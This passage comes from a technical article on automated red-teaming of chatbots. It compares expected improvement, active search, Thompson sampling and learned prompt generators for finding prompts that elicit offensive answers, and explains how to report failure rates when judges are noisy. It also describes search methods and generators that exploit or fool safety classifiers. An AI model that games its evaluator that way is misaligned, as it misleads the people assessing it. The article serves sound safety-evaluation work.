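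The researchers also tested two chatbots based on GPT-3.5, the largest in the study, with 5,000 tries each on the Bot Adversarial Dialogue pool. For Friend chat, 10.7% of tries were flagged with random choice, 40.4% with EI, 40.8% with ranking, and 52.5% with EI plus the classifier. For Marv, which is deliberately sarcastic, the figures in the same order were 35.5%, 76.3%, 85.4% and 88.1%. Simple ranking again did at least as well as EI alone.

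### Edited prompts and the human check

A second version of the method could change up to three words of a prompt before trying it. It got far more of BlenderBot-3B's answers flagged: 39.1% on the Bloom questions, 70.8% on the OPT-66B questions, 44.0% on ConvAI2, 41.3% on Empathetic Dialogues and 65.2% on Bot Adversarial Dialogue. The pool no longer capped this rate, because editing creates new prompts.

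Lee and colleagues compared the new version of EI with two earlier methods in which a language model writes new prompts. One shows the model a few prompts from the pool, favoring those with high scores, and the other fine-tunes the model on prompts that caused failures. The better of the two reached 12.0% on the Bloom questions and 16.4% on ConvAI2. Both methods first needed the target's answers to the entire pool, which took a million extra queries on the Bloom questions. But the new version's lead over plain EI doesn't measure how well EI chooses prompts, because the new version could draw on a larger set of them.

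To check some of these results, the researchers drew 500 tries at random from the ConvAI2 runs for each of three methods and asked three crowd workers to vote on whether each exchange was offensive. The last column of the table, calculated from the published counts, gives the share of exchanges people found acceptable that the judge flagged.

| Method | Flagged by judge | Flagged by people | Flagged by both | Precision | False-positive rate |
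|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model shown examples | 55 | 48 | 21 | 38% | 7.5% |
| Fine-tuned model | 89 | 48 | 25 | 28% | 14% |
| EI with edits | 224 | 186 | 131 | 58% | 30% |

By human count, EI with edits found nearly four times as many failures as either competing method, which is the best evidence in the paper that the method works.

The same table suggests that the search exploited the judge's mistakes. Lee and colleagues take the higher precision as a sign that this problem wasn't severe, but precision rises when failures are more common, and people found failures in 37% of the EI sample and only 10% of the others. The false-positive rate is a fairer comparison, and it was 30% for EI, at least twice the rate for either of the other samples. On random ConvAI2 prompts it can hardly have been much above 1%, because the judge flagged only 1.1% of those answers. Part of the increase might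 have another cause, such as edited prompts drawing more borderline answers. But if the rate had stayed at 7.5%, about 85% of the judge's flags in the EI sample would have been correct, instead of 58%.

Nobody checked random choice or plain EI in this way. The rise from 0.8% to 10.3% on the Bloom questions was therefore measured only by the judge that also guided the search, and an unknown part of it consists of false flags. The researchers suggest raising the threshold for counting an answer as a failure, or using a limited number of human scores during the search, but they tested neither.

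### What the experiments leave open

Lee and colleagues never compared EI with another acquisition function. Their appendices vary the diversity penalty and add a penalty for unnatural wording, but every version uses EI. The experiments therefore show that a surrogate with EI beats random choice, but not how much of the gain comes from EI. An obvious comparison would be a greedy search that uses the same surrogate and always tries the prompt with the highest predicted score. Capped EI is often close to that rule, so the greedy search might have done about as well.

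The study also contains almost no discussion of noise. Its formulas for the surrogate have no noise term, and its appendices don't cover the subject. This omission did little harm for most of the chatbots, because they used *greedy decoding*, which is equivalent to a temperature of zero. A prompt then gets the same answer every time, so its failure probability is either 0 or 1, and the observations are close to the exact ones EI was designed for. Repeating a prompt is pointless in that case, and the search never tried one twice.

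Red-teaming is harder when the model's answers vary, because the search would drop a prompt that fails 30% of the time after one clean answer and never return to it. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* addresses this problem. On AIR-Bench, a collection of safety tests, concentrating repeats on the clean-looking prompts with the highest predicted risk raised the yield of hidden failures.

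Failures were also fairly common in these pools. On Bot Adversarial Dialogue, random choice would have produced about 5,000 flagged answers, so a team could have filled its report without any search. The Bloom questions are a better test because their failure rate was only 0.8%. The 50 starting prompts had a 67% chance of containing no failure, yet the search still worked, probably helped by the graded scores. But 0.8% is still high for a carefully trained model, and none of the experiments tested a rate near one in 10,000. At that rate, the million Bloom questions would contain only 100 failures, and 20,000 random tries would find about two.

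### Studies since 2023

No published red-teaming study appears to have used the knowledge gradient (KG). The closest work is *A Sequential Optimal Learning Approach to Automated Prompt Engineering* (2025), which uses KG to improve ordinary prompts when only a few evaluations are possible. Its method describes each prompt by a set of interpretable features, maintains beliefs about how each feature affects the model's response, and chooses the next prompt to test by how much the result is expected to improve the final prompt. A red team could use this method by scoring prompts on how often they cause failures. However, the method would search for the single worst prompt, and rare failures and judge errors would still make red-teaming difficult.

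*GASP* (2024) also uses Bayesian optimization to help generate adversarial text, and *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models* (2024) applies it to systems that label images. The method in *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay and Semantic-Preserving Prompt Rewriting* (2024) also learns from past attempts, but its surrogate is a language model instead of a Gaussian process. It chooses which past attempts to draw on with a *bandit algorithm*, a rule that favors options that have worked well so far. The paper contrasts this approach with Lee's.

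The closest successor is ProEval, by Huang and colleagues, which also searches a pool with a Gaussian process. It replaces EI with a rule that chooses the most uncertain prompt among those likely enough to fail. In 100 tries on Gemini 2.5 Flash with multi-step reasoning questions, 48.0% were failures, compared with 17.3% for random choice. On school mathematics, the figures were 30.0% and 7.0%. A failure here was a wrong answer, which is much easier to judge than a harmful one. The surrogate also started with results from other models. The failures were less varied than those from random choice, scoring about 0.7 against 1.0 on an embedding-based measure.

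Huang and colleagues criticize Bayesian red teaming for depending on a penalty to force diversity, but they didn't test their own method against it. Like Lee's team, they avoided most of the noise, in their case by setting the target's temperature to zero. They also treated yes-or-no results as if they had normally distributed noise. This approximation is less risky when 7% to 17% of random tries fail than when 1% do.

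Feedback also helps in searches that use neither EI nor a Gaussian process. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) tests assistants that answer questions about meetings, using language-model agents that adjust their questions after seeing the evaluator's verdicts. The agents found 2.5 times as many failures per question as random probing did. Evaluating the answers used most of the computing, so the agents also found more failures for the same amount of computing.

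*Red-Bandit* (2025) fixes one of the weaknesses in the 2023 design. It uses a bandit algorithm to choose among attack styles, with rewards from a safety classifier called Llama Guard, and then scores the results with separate evaluators. The attacks also did well with those evaluators, which the paper takes as evidence that the system hadn't simply learned to fool Llama Guard. This evidence is weaker if the evaluators tend to make the same mistakes as Llama Guard.

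## Which other policies suit the search for many failures?

Lee and colleagues had to cap the incumbent to make expected improvement (EI) search for many failures instead of one extreme one. Several other policies don't need this change because they are designed for a different goal than EI.

Suppose the worst prompt a team has found makes the model fail 60% of the time, and ten tries remain. The team can spend them on any of three groups of ten untried prompts:

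| Group | Mean failure probability | Standard deviation | EI against 0.60 | Expected failures in ten tries | Expected new subjects with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewordings of the worst prompt | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Long shots, each on a new subject | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.006 | 2 | 2 |
| Steady prompts, each on a new subject | 0.30 | 0.05 | 8 × 10⁻¹² | 3 | 3 |

EI favors the long shots because one might be much worse than the incumbent. It practically never tries the steady prompts, which have almost no chance of beating 60%. The knowledge gradient (KG) ranks the groups in the same order. But the rewordings suit a team that wants as many failures as possible, and the steady prompts suit a team that wants different failures.

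### Active search

*Active search* is the problem of finding as many members of a rare class as possible in a fixed number of tries. Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying*, define the value of a search as a simple count:

value = y₁ + y₂ + … + y_T

Here T is the number of tries, and yᵢ is 1 if try i finds a positive (for a red team, a failure) and 0 otherwise. With one try left, the best choice is the prompt most likely to produce a failure. The *one-step rule* chooses this way on every try and doesn't require a prompt to beat an incumbent.

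With more tries left, the likeliest prompt isn't always the best choice. Garnett and colleagues show this with three items, which could be prompts. Prompts 1 and 2 either both fail or both pass, and the chance that they fail is 20%. Prompt 3 is unrelated and has a 30% chance of failing. With two tries, the one-step rule takes prompt 3 and then prompt 1 or 2, and finds 0.5 failures on average. Starting with prompt 1 is better:

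0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.64

If prompt 1 fails, the team knows that prompt 2 will fail too, and otherwise it can still try prompt 3. The advantage comes from counting the failures of prompts 1 and 2 separately. If the two prompts are rewordings that expose the same fault, and the team counts that fault once, either order finds 0.5 faults on average.

The plain count therefore doesn't produce variety, and in the ten-try example it favors the rewordings. A team that wants different failures can count only the first failure on each subject. The one-step rule then picks the most likely failure among subjects that have none so far, so it chooses the steady prompts. Someone has to decide what counts as a separate subject, and a poor grouping will hide some faults and count others twice.

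Garnett and colleagues tested active search on a network of 38,079 scientific papers, about 6% of which came from one machine-learning conference. The search had 500 tries to find those papers, starting from one example. The one-step rule found 167 on average, looking two steps ahead found 180, and looking three steps ahead found 187. Random choice would have found 29. Computing time grows exponentially with the number of steps. A single choice with four steps would have taken about 30,500 years by brute force, though a method for discarding hopeless candidates cut this to about 12 minutes.

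### Valuing the rest of the budget

Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery*, describe a shortcut called *efficient nonmyopic search* (ENS). It rates each prompt as though the team would spend all its remaining tries at once, right after seeing the next result. With t tries left:

ENS(x) = P(x fails) + E[sum of the t − 1 highest failure probabilities among the other prompts, after trying x]

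The second term measures how much the result would help the team choose its remaining prompts. Suppose a result lets the team replace 100 of its planned prompts with others that are each 2 percentage points more likely to produce a failure. The team can then expect two extra failures. With only five tries left, the same improvement per prompt would add at most 0.1 expected failures. On the last try the second term is zero, so ENS becomes the one-step rule.

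Jiang and colleagues tested ENS on 120 drug-discovery problems, each with between 200 and 1,488 active compounds hidden among 100,000 inactive ones. With 500 tries, the one-step rule found 289 active compounds on average, two-step look-ahead found 297, and ENS found 303. With a different numerical description of the compounds, the figures were 255, 261 and 276. In a search for metal alloys with 900 tries, ENS had found slightly fewer than the one-step rule after 100 tries (89 against 91) but more by the end (815 against 798).

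These are gains of 2% to 8% over the one-step rule. Using feedback at all mattered much more, since a baseline that labeled about 5,000 random compounds and then tried the 500 that looked best found only 189 with the first description. For a red team, the one-step rule may be the better place to start, because Jiang and colleagues warn that looking ahead could hurt when the model behind the probabilities is wrong. That risk is real, as text embeddings predicted failures poorly in the ProEval tests. Jiang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with a practical (polynomial) running time can always come within a fixed factor of the best possible policy.

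ENS also requires a lot of computation when the pool is large. A naive version takes time proportional to n² log n for n candidates. *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning* (2024) identifies this as a serious obstacle for large search spaces and for systems that must choose quickly. The one-step rule only has to find the candidate with the highest probability in the pool.

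Choosing in batches finds fewer targets. On ten of the drug problems, the one-step rule found 270 compounds when it chose one at a time and 208 in batches of 100. ENS fell less, from 295 to 264, with a version designed for batches. Building a batch takes less computation if every earlier pick in it is assumed to have the same result, as in the Constant Liar shortcut. In batches of 50, assuming that earlier picks were negative led to 269 finds, while assuming they were positive led to 185. An assumed negative lowers the probabilities of similar items, so the batch is more varied.

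### What false flags do to the count

Active search assumes that each try reveals the truth. If the judge's flags take the place of true failures, the count can rise while the number of failures falls. Take the earlier fraud and poison prompts, and suppose the team could spend 1,000 tries on prompts like one or the other:

| Kind of prompt | Flags | True failures among them |
|---|---|---|
| Like the fraud prompt | 284 | 270 |
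| Like the poison prompt | 378 | 45 |

The one-step rule picks the second kind, and gets one-sixth as many real failures.

In *Nonmyopic Multifidelity Active Search*, Nguyen, Modiri and Garnett (2021) avoid this by counting only positives that an expensive, exact source has confirmed. A cheap, unreliable source helps choose what to send to the exact one, much as a judge could help choose answers for human review. They simulated the unreliable source by swapping the labels of equal numbers of positives and negatives, so that either 10% or 30% of its positive labels were false. The table shows how many active compounds each policy found with 300 exact labels and five unreliable labels for each exact one, using the first description of the compounds.

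| Policy | 10% of cheap positives false | 30% of cheap positives false |
|---|---|---|
| ENS, ignoring the cheap source | 218 | 213 |
| Upper confidence bound, both sources | 238 | 206 |
| ENS extended to both sources | 250 | 230 |

An *upper confidence bound* rule tries the option with the highest optimistic estimate, the mean plus a multiple of the uncertainty. With the less reliable low-fidelity source, this rule did slightly worse than a search that ignored the source. The extended ENS kept a clear advantage, but conditions were favorable because the false positives were scattered at random and at least 70% of the positives from that source were correct, compared with 18% of the flags in the earlier base-rate example. A judge that is wrong about a whole subject would harm the search more.

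Active search also treats each item as permanently positive or negative, so it never tries one twice, which is a weakness when answers to the same prompt vary. The AIR-Bench experiment in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* used a separate run of 150 answers per prompt to see which clean-looking prompts would eventually fail.

### Classifying prompts against a threshold

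Sometimes a developer sets a limit, for example that no prompt should cause a failure more than 10% of the time. The task is then to sort the pool into prompts above and below the limit, which statisticians call *level set estimation*. *An (ε, δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion* (2025) describes a common approach. The surrogate gives each prompt a range of plausible values. Prompts whose range lies entirely on one side of the threshold θ go into the upper or lower set, and the rest stay undetermined. The search tries the prompt that is hardest to classify. With a normal belief, the chance of putting a prompt on the wrong side is

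Φ(−|μ − θ| / σ)

With a threshold of 0.10, a prompt with a mean of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.05 has a 34% chance of being below the threshold. With the same standard deviation, a prompt with a mean of 0.50 has practically no chance of being below it. The search therefore retries the first prompt and skips the second, while EI would do the opposite. At the end, a team can report every prompt whose probability of exceeding the threshold is above a chosen level, as in *Robust Super-Level Set Estimation using Gaussian Processes* (2018). Raising that level reduces false positives but misses more failing prompts.

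ProEval uses this approach. Huang and colleagues say its aim is to map all the inputs on which the model fails, and they contrast this with Lee's optimization.

The weakness is that borderline prompts can use up the budget. If a prompt's mean sits exactly on the threshold, its chance of misclassification is 50% however small its standard deviation. Yang and colleagues show that the best long-run policy for this task divides tries among prompts in proportion to the noise variance divided by the squared distance from the threshold. For yes-or-no results and a threshold of 10%, a prompt that fails 12% of the time needs about 50 times as many tries as one that fails 30% of the time. Few developers would care much about the difference between 10% and 12%, so it makes sense to leave prompts close to the threshold unclassified.

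Yang's version of improved KG for thresholds did well in tests with normally distributed noise. One task was to find which of ten cartoon captions had an average funniness score above 1.4. After 10,000 ratings, the policy chose the wrong set in 7% of runs, compared with 29% when every caption got the same number of ratings. The two captions that qualified averaged 1.42 and 1.49, so much of the work was in classifying a borderline caption.

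Beta beliefs fit yes-or-no results better. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) uses them to estimate how many prompts in a benchmark exceed a threshold, and compares a greedy choice of prompts with taking them in turn. On three benchmarks, the greedy rule had tried every prompt within an average of two answers per prompt. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, it needed an average of four, because with a threshold of 0.95 it kept returning to prompts it hadn't settled. That is practical for a few hundred prompts, but for a million the team would need a surrogate to share information between prompts.

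*Where World Models Break* (2026) compares methods for finding errors in world models, which predict how an environment will change. The goal was weaker than finding many failures, since a run needed only one input above a threshold to succeed. With 64 tries on 12,016 candidates, random search succeeded in 10.9% of runs, an upper confidence bound rule in 40.6%, and the paper's own method, BasinLens, in 54.7%. The gap between the last two could be due to chance (p = 0.061), but both clearly beat random search.

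### Thompson sampling

*Thompson sampling* tries each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the team's current beliefs (Russo and Van Roy, 2017, *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*). The software draws one plausible value for every option from those beliefs, tries the option with the highest draw, and updates the beliefs. The usual objective is the total reward collected along the way, so every failure counts. The method works with any noise model that software can draw from, including beta beliefs for yes-or-no verdicts.

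Thompson sampling can keep learning where KG stops. Suppose prompts on one topic are known to fail half the time. Prompts on another topic fail either 75% or 25% of the time, and the team gives the higher rate a 20% chance. A single failure on the second topic would raise its expected rate only to 46%, still below the first topic's 50%, so one more try there has a KG of zero. In Russo and Van Roy's version of this example, a rule that adds KG to each option's mean stays with the known option forever. Thompson sampling would start by giving the uncertain topic 20% of the tries. However, KG can choose an option that can't be the best if its result would reveal which one is, while Thompson sampling and EI never choose such an option.

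Thompson sampling is a poor way to choose among a million unrelated prompts. With the clustered prior from earlier, Beta(0.02, 1.98), the highest of a million draws will usually be about 0.99. A prompt known to fail 30% of the time will almost never beat that, so the search amounts to trying new prompts at random. Thompson sampling works better on a few dozen topics or attack styles, or with a surrogate that connects the prompts. It is easy to run in batches, since the software can make a fresh set of draws for each try. *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (2024) ran a variant that updated its beliefs only once every 500 observations.

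Recent evidence is mixed and depends on the goal. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) tests agents that use tools and weights each failure by its impact. With 50 trials, or 6% of the available scenarios, Thompson sampling recovered 86.1% of what a search with perfect knowledge could have found, compared with 24.9% for uniform allocation. The Thompson sampling version also used scenario features available before the run, so the gain can't be attributed to the sampling rule alone.

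The task in *BOReFT* (2026) was to find hidden words in the guessing game Semantle. LogEI found 14 of 30 targets, an upper confidence bound rule found 10, and Thompson sampling found 5. Each game has a single best answer, which is the kind of problem EI was designed for. The number of queries also matters when choosing among attack styles. *Red-Bandit* outperformed a rival method, Atoxia, only when it had enough queries to find out which style worked best.

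### Ranking a shortlist

Once a search has found many failures, a team may want to know which prompt is the worst. *Top-two EI* and *optimal computing budget allocation* suit this later stage, when the team can try each prompt on a shortlist many times. Both are designed to minimize the chance of picking the wrong prompt.

Qin, Klabjan and Russo introduced top-two EI in *Improving the Expected Improvement Algorithm*. On each try, the software flips a coin. On heads it tries the prompt with the highest EI, which we can call j. On tails it tries the challenger, the prompt i with the largest expected improvement over j:

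EI(i over j) = s f((μᵢ − μⱼ)/s), with s = √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)

Unlike ordinary EI, this formula allows for uncertainty about both prompts. The coin prevents the search from using nearly all its tries on the leader. With a fair coin, the leader ends up with half the tries, and the rule divides the other half optimally among the rivals. In the long run, this split needs at most twice as many tries as the best possible division.

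The paper's tests used five options, each with normal noise of the same known variance. The table shows the average number of measurements needed to reach a given confidence in the best option.

| True means | 95%: EI | 95%: top-two EI | 99.99%: KG | 99.99%: top-two EI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 1, 1, 1 | 239 | 15 | 76 | 62 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 385 | 17 | 81 | 67 |
| 2, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 1,525 | 24 | 87 | 76 |

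Top-two EI needed far fewer measurements than EI, but KG needed only 14% to 22% more than top-two EI. A team that already uses KG therefore has less reason to switch to top-two EI than a team that uses EI.

*Optimal computing budget allocation* (OCBA) calculates how many tries each prompt should have had by now, and gives the next ones to the prompts that are furthest behind. It assumes normal noise but lets the variance differ between prompts, which helps with yes-or-no verdicts. If nᵢ is the number of tries on rival i, and L is the current leader, the shares satisfy

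nᵢ ∝ σᵢ² / (μ_L − μᵢ)², and n_L = σ_L √(Σ nᵢ²/σᵢ²)

where σᵢ is now the standard deviation of the noise in one result. For three finalists that fail 60%, 55% and 30% of the time, OCBA would divide 1,000 tries into roughly 490, 500 and 10. The third prompt is so far behind that a few tries are enough to rule it out. OCBA should do better than EI, which gives the leader too many tries, and better than KG when there are many rivals, because KG gives the leader too few. It can also plan hundreds of tries in one round.

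Wang and Powell cite an earlier comparison in which OCBA was among the stronger methods, but in their own experiments no policy was best on every kind of problem. They recommend testing policies on the problem at hand instead of relying on theoretical guarantees.

### Random sampling and learned generators

Random sampling needs no surrogate and almost no computing, and a team can send all 20,000 tries at once with no loss. It also gives an unbiased estimate of the pool's failure rate. It should beat EI and KG when similar prompts don't fail at similar rates, or when tries cost less than the computing needed to choose them. It is also a sensible start, because the other rules need some failures to work from. But it keeps using tries on subjects that have produced no failures.

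A *learned generator* is a second language model that writes new prompts instead of choosing them from a pool, and feedback from earlier tries changes what it writes next. Usually, a classifier rates each of the target's answers, and the rating becomes the generator's reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. This design has the same problem as a search for the single worst prompt, because the generator can get a high reward by repeating a few prompts that work.

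In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) added rewards for novelty, so a prompt gets a smaller reward if it resembles earlier ones in wording or meaning. They report that their method had wider coverage than existing methods and that its attacks were at least as effective. According to MIT's *A faster, better way to prevent an AI chatbot from giving toxic responses* (2024), their prompt generator quickly produced 196 prompts that drew toxic answers from a chatbot that developers had trained to avoid them.

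A generator uses many queries in training before it becomes useful, so it suits teams with large budgets and a low cost per query. It also learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. The MIT researchers had to add a reward for natural language because nonsense text could get a high toxicity score from the classifier. That reward would not prevent false flags on more plausible text, so people need to check samples of the flagged answers during training, before the generator learns to produce thousands more like them.

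### Matching the policy to the task

The batch sizes below are rough guides, and the noise column describes what remains after the team has dealt with persistent judge errors.

| Goal | Noise | Batch size | Suitable policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many failing prompts as possible | Little; answers rarely change | 1 to 100 | Active search: the one-step rule, or ENS if the surrogate predicts well |
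| Failures on many different subjects | Little; answers rarely change | 1 to 100 | Active search that counts each subject once |
| Every prompt above a set failure rate | Answers vary | 1 to 100 | Threshold classification, with an unresolved band around the limit |
| Many failures from a few dozen topics or attack styles | Yes-or-no verdicts | Up to several hundred | Thompson sampling on the groups |
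| The worst prompt on a shortlist | About equal for all prompts | 1 | Top-two EI |
| The worst prompt on a shortlist | Differs between prompts | Hundreds | OCBA |
| A first look at a pool, or an overall failure rate | Any | Unlimited | Random sampling |
| Failures that no prompt in the pool would reveal | Graded scores that are hard to fool | Hundreds or more | A learned generator with novelty rewards |

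## What can be reported after an adaptive search?

In Lee and colleagues' 2023 experiments, expected improvement raised the flagged share of BlenderBot-3B's answers from 0.8% to 10.3% with the same chatbot and the same Bloom pool. The share of failures among chosen prompts depends on the search as much as on the model, so a team can't report it as the model's failure rate. Even the 0.8% applies only to that pool, because real users don't send its machine-written questions in the same proportions.

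Most of what a team would like to report after a search needs some data that the search didn't select.

### Why the top score is too high

Imagine a team that tries each of 1,000 prompts 20 times. The model fails on every one of them 10% of the time, and the judge makes no mistakes. Some prompts will still look worse than others by luck, and the top one will have about 7 failures in its 20 tries. The team would then report a rate of about 37% for a prompt whose true rate is 10%. The more prompts it compares, the larger the exaggeration:

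| Prompts compared | Average top score | True failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 21% | 10% |
| 100 | 30% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 10% |

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyzes this effect in business decisions, where a firm picks the project with the highest estimated value and, on average, gets less than it estimated. If three options are equally good and the estimation errors are normally distributed, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With ten options, it is too high by 1.54.

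*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that, if scores are unbiased, the top score doesn't underestimate its prompt's true value on average. The top-scoring prompt has a score at least as high as the truly worst prompt's, and a true value no higher. Its score therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the worst prompt's score exceeds its own. Because the scores are unbiased, the worst prompt's excess averages zero, so the top-scoring prompt's excess averages at least zero.

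The overestimate shrinks when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than the original paper reported. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the original figure was 0.22 standard deviations. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction raises it to 0.54, even though the highest-scoring option is the best one 73% of the time.

Smith and Winkler propose combining each score with a prior, as a surrogate does when it computes a posterior mean. This removes the bias if the prior is right. In the example, a surrogate whose prior correctly treated all the prompts as alike would estimate 10% for the top one. Ben-Haim asks where such a prior would come from. A red team's posterior means also estimate how often the judge flags a prompt, not how often a human would. Having humans label fresh answers avoids both problems.

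### Confirming the shortlist

1. Freeze the shortlist, the model version and its settings, and write down what counts as a failure.
2. Decide how many fresh answers to collect for each prompt, collect exactly that many, and leave out every answer from the search.
3. Have people score the fresh answers, or use a judge that played no part in the search.
4. Report the failures and tries for every prompt on the list, with intervals, including the prompts that didn't fail again.

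Step 2 fixes the number in advance because a team that stops whenever a prompt looks bad enough will tend to stop when noise has made the prompt look worse than it is. Step 3 matters because a search can come to favor prompts that the judge gets wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* warns of this for attacks that feed the judge's verdicts back into the optimization, as expected improvement and the knowledge gradient do. A second judge is a weaker check than a person, since the judges in that audit often made the same mistakes.

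If a prompt fails on 14 of 50 fresh answers, its estimated failure probability is 28%, and the Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, runs from 17% to 42%. That interval is valid if the team named the prompt in advance. If the team instead tests ten prompts this way and reports only the highest result, that result will tend to be too high, which is the optimizer's curse again on a smaller scale. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error among the ten prompts, widens the interval to between 14% and 48%.

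If the target always gives the same answer to the same prompt, one careful human label settles whether the prompt causes a failure.

### Recovering a failure rate

The simplest way to estimate a rate is to draw a separate random sample of prompts, in proportion to how often people use them. A team with 20,000 tries could set aside 2,000 for this and use the rest for the search.

A team can also recover a rate from the search itself if the software chose prompts at random with known, unequal probabilities. Let w(x) be a prompt's share of use, πₜ(x) the probability that the software would choose it on try t, and yₜ equal 1 if try t produced a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate over T tries is

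rate = (1/T) Σ w(xₜ) yₜ / πₜ(xₜ)

Dividing by the selection probability corrects for the search choosing some prompts more often than others. If the software was ten times as likely to choose one prompt as another, that prompt appears ten times as often, on average, but counts one-tenth as much each time. The probabilities may depend on earlier results, as long as the software records each probability when it chooses the prompt.

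For example, suppose a team suspects 5% of a pool and gives that part half of its 4,000 tries. It finds 100 failures there and 2 in the other half of its tries. The raw share is 102/4,000, or 2.6%. With equal use of every prompt, the reweighted rate is

0.05 × 100/2,000 + 0.95 × 2/2,000 = 0.35%

The standard error is about 0.07 percentage points, and nearly 90% of the variance comes from the two failures in the neglected part of the pool.

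Weighting results by the inverse of their selection probability doesn't work for expected improvement or the knowledge gradient in their usual form. Both always choose the prompt with the highest value, so every other prompt has a selection probability of zero, and weighting can't correct for prompts they could never choose. Thompson sampling chooses at random, but in a large pool some probabilities are so small that a single failure can dominate the estimate.

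### Correcting a flag rate

Random selection solves the first problem, but a judge's errors remain. The earlier correction for a single prompt also works for a whole random sample:

θ = (q − a)/(s − a)

Here θ is the sample's true failure rate, q is its flag rate, and s and a are the judge's average sensitivity and false-positive rate on it. Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the earlier base-rate example (s = 0.90, a = 0.02 and a flag rate of 2.44%), the formula gives 0.0044/0.88 = 0.5%, which is correct. But it depends on a small difference between two larger numbers, so a slight error in the false-positive rate ruins it:

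| Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1.06% |
| 2.0% | 0.50% |
| 2.5% | −0.07% |

*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the estimated rate is negative, and therefore meaningless, whenever the flag rate is below the false-positive rate.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate. With n verdicts, m₀ labeled acceptable answers and m₁ labeled failures, it is approximately

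[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − θ)² a(1 − a)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − a)²

When failures are rare, the middle term dominates. In the example, the standard error would be 0.18 percentage points if the team knew the error rates exactly. Estimating the false-positive rate from 500 labeled acceptable answers raises it to 0.73 points, which is more than the failure rate, and extra verdicts can't reduce the uncertainty that this estimate adds.

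Fiedler recommends checking s − a before trusting any correction, because the variance grows with 1/(s − a)². This check is necessary, but a red team can pass it and still have a useless estimate. Here s − a is high, at 0.88, and the estimate is useless only because failures are rare.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues found that their intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time in simulations with 1,000 verdicts and 200 labels. On Chatbot Arena, where they estimated how often people prefer one model's answers, coverage ran from 95% to 99%, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide. That width may be acceptable for a win rate near one half. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) carefully applies the same correction to 65,704 pairs of comments about scientific papers. Its judge was right on 91 of 94 pairs that people had labeled as not similar, and the intervals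 include the uncertainty in that count. The false-positive rate of 3.2% has a standard error of 1.8 points, which would be too large for estimating a failure rate below 1%.

Limiting the judge's error rates to plausible values can steady the estimate. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) fit the failure rate and both error rates together, keeping the error rates within ranges that the human labels support. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they used separate error rates for answers on which the judge was more or less confident. The estimate becomes biased if the ranges exclude the true error rates.

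### Combining verdicts with human labels

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) doesn't need the judge's error rates. It takes the flag rate on a large sample and subtracts the judge's average error on a smaller sample with human labels:

rate = (flag rate on the large sample) − (average of verdict minus human label on the small sample)

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight, which can shrink toward zero if the judge is poor. For yes-or-no results, PPI++ with the best weight has the lowest variance of any well-behaved estimator under the same assumptions.

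The table applies their formulas to the example, with 10,000 verdicts and human labels on another 500 random answers. The true rate is 0.5%. The Rogan–Gladen row assumes the sensitivity is known, which favors that method.

| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.73 |
| PPI | 0.65 |
| The 500 human labels alone | 0.32 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 0.29 |

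Two of the three methods that use the judge do worse than ignoring it, because the raw verdicts contain more mistakes than there are failures. PPI++ avoids this by giving the verdicts a weight of only about 0.18, which makes the 10,000 verdicts worth about 90 extra human labels. At the earlier prices, the verdicts are still worth buying if human labels cost $5 each, but not if they cost 47 cents. With 500 labels, the team should expect only two or three failures, which is too few for a normal approximation, so it needs an exact interval. For two failures, that interval would be 0.05% to 1.4%.

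PPI also requires the labeled answers to resemble the large sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues simulated a case in which the judge's error rates stayed the same but the labeled set had a different share of correct answers, and only the Rogan–Gladen correction remained unbiased. That correction still depends on the error rates staying the same, which they probably don't in labels left over from a search, because a search steers toward answers on which the judge raises false alarms. It's safer to label a random subset of the answers whose rate the team wants to know.

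### Testing whether a model meets a limit

Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether the failure rate is below a limit τ. Feng and colleagues built a test for this in *Noisy but Valid*. It presumes that the model fails too often, and certifies it only if the evidence is strong enough to reject that presumption:

1. Estimate s and a from a small random sample with human labels.
2. Work out the flag rate to expect from a model exactly at the limit, q′ = a + (s − a)τ.
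3. Lower that figure to allow for chance in the verdicts and in the estimates of s and a.
4. Certify the model if its flag rate on a large random sample is below the lowered figure.

For a 5% risk of certifying a bad model, the threshold is

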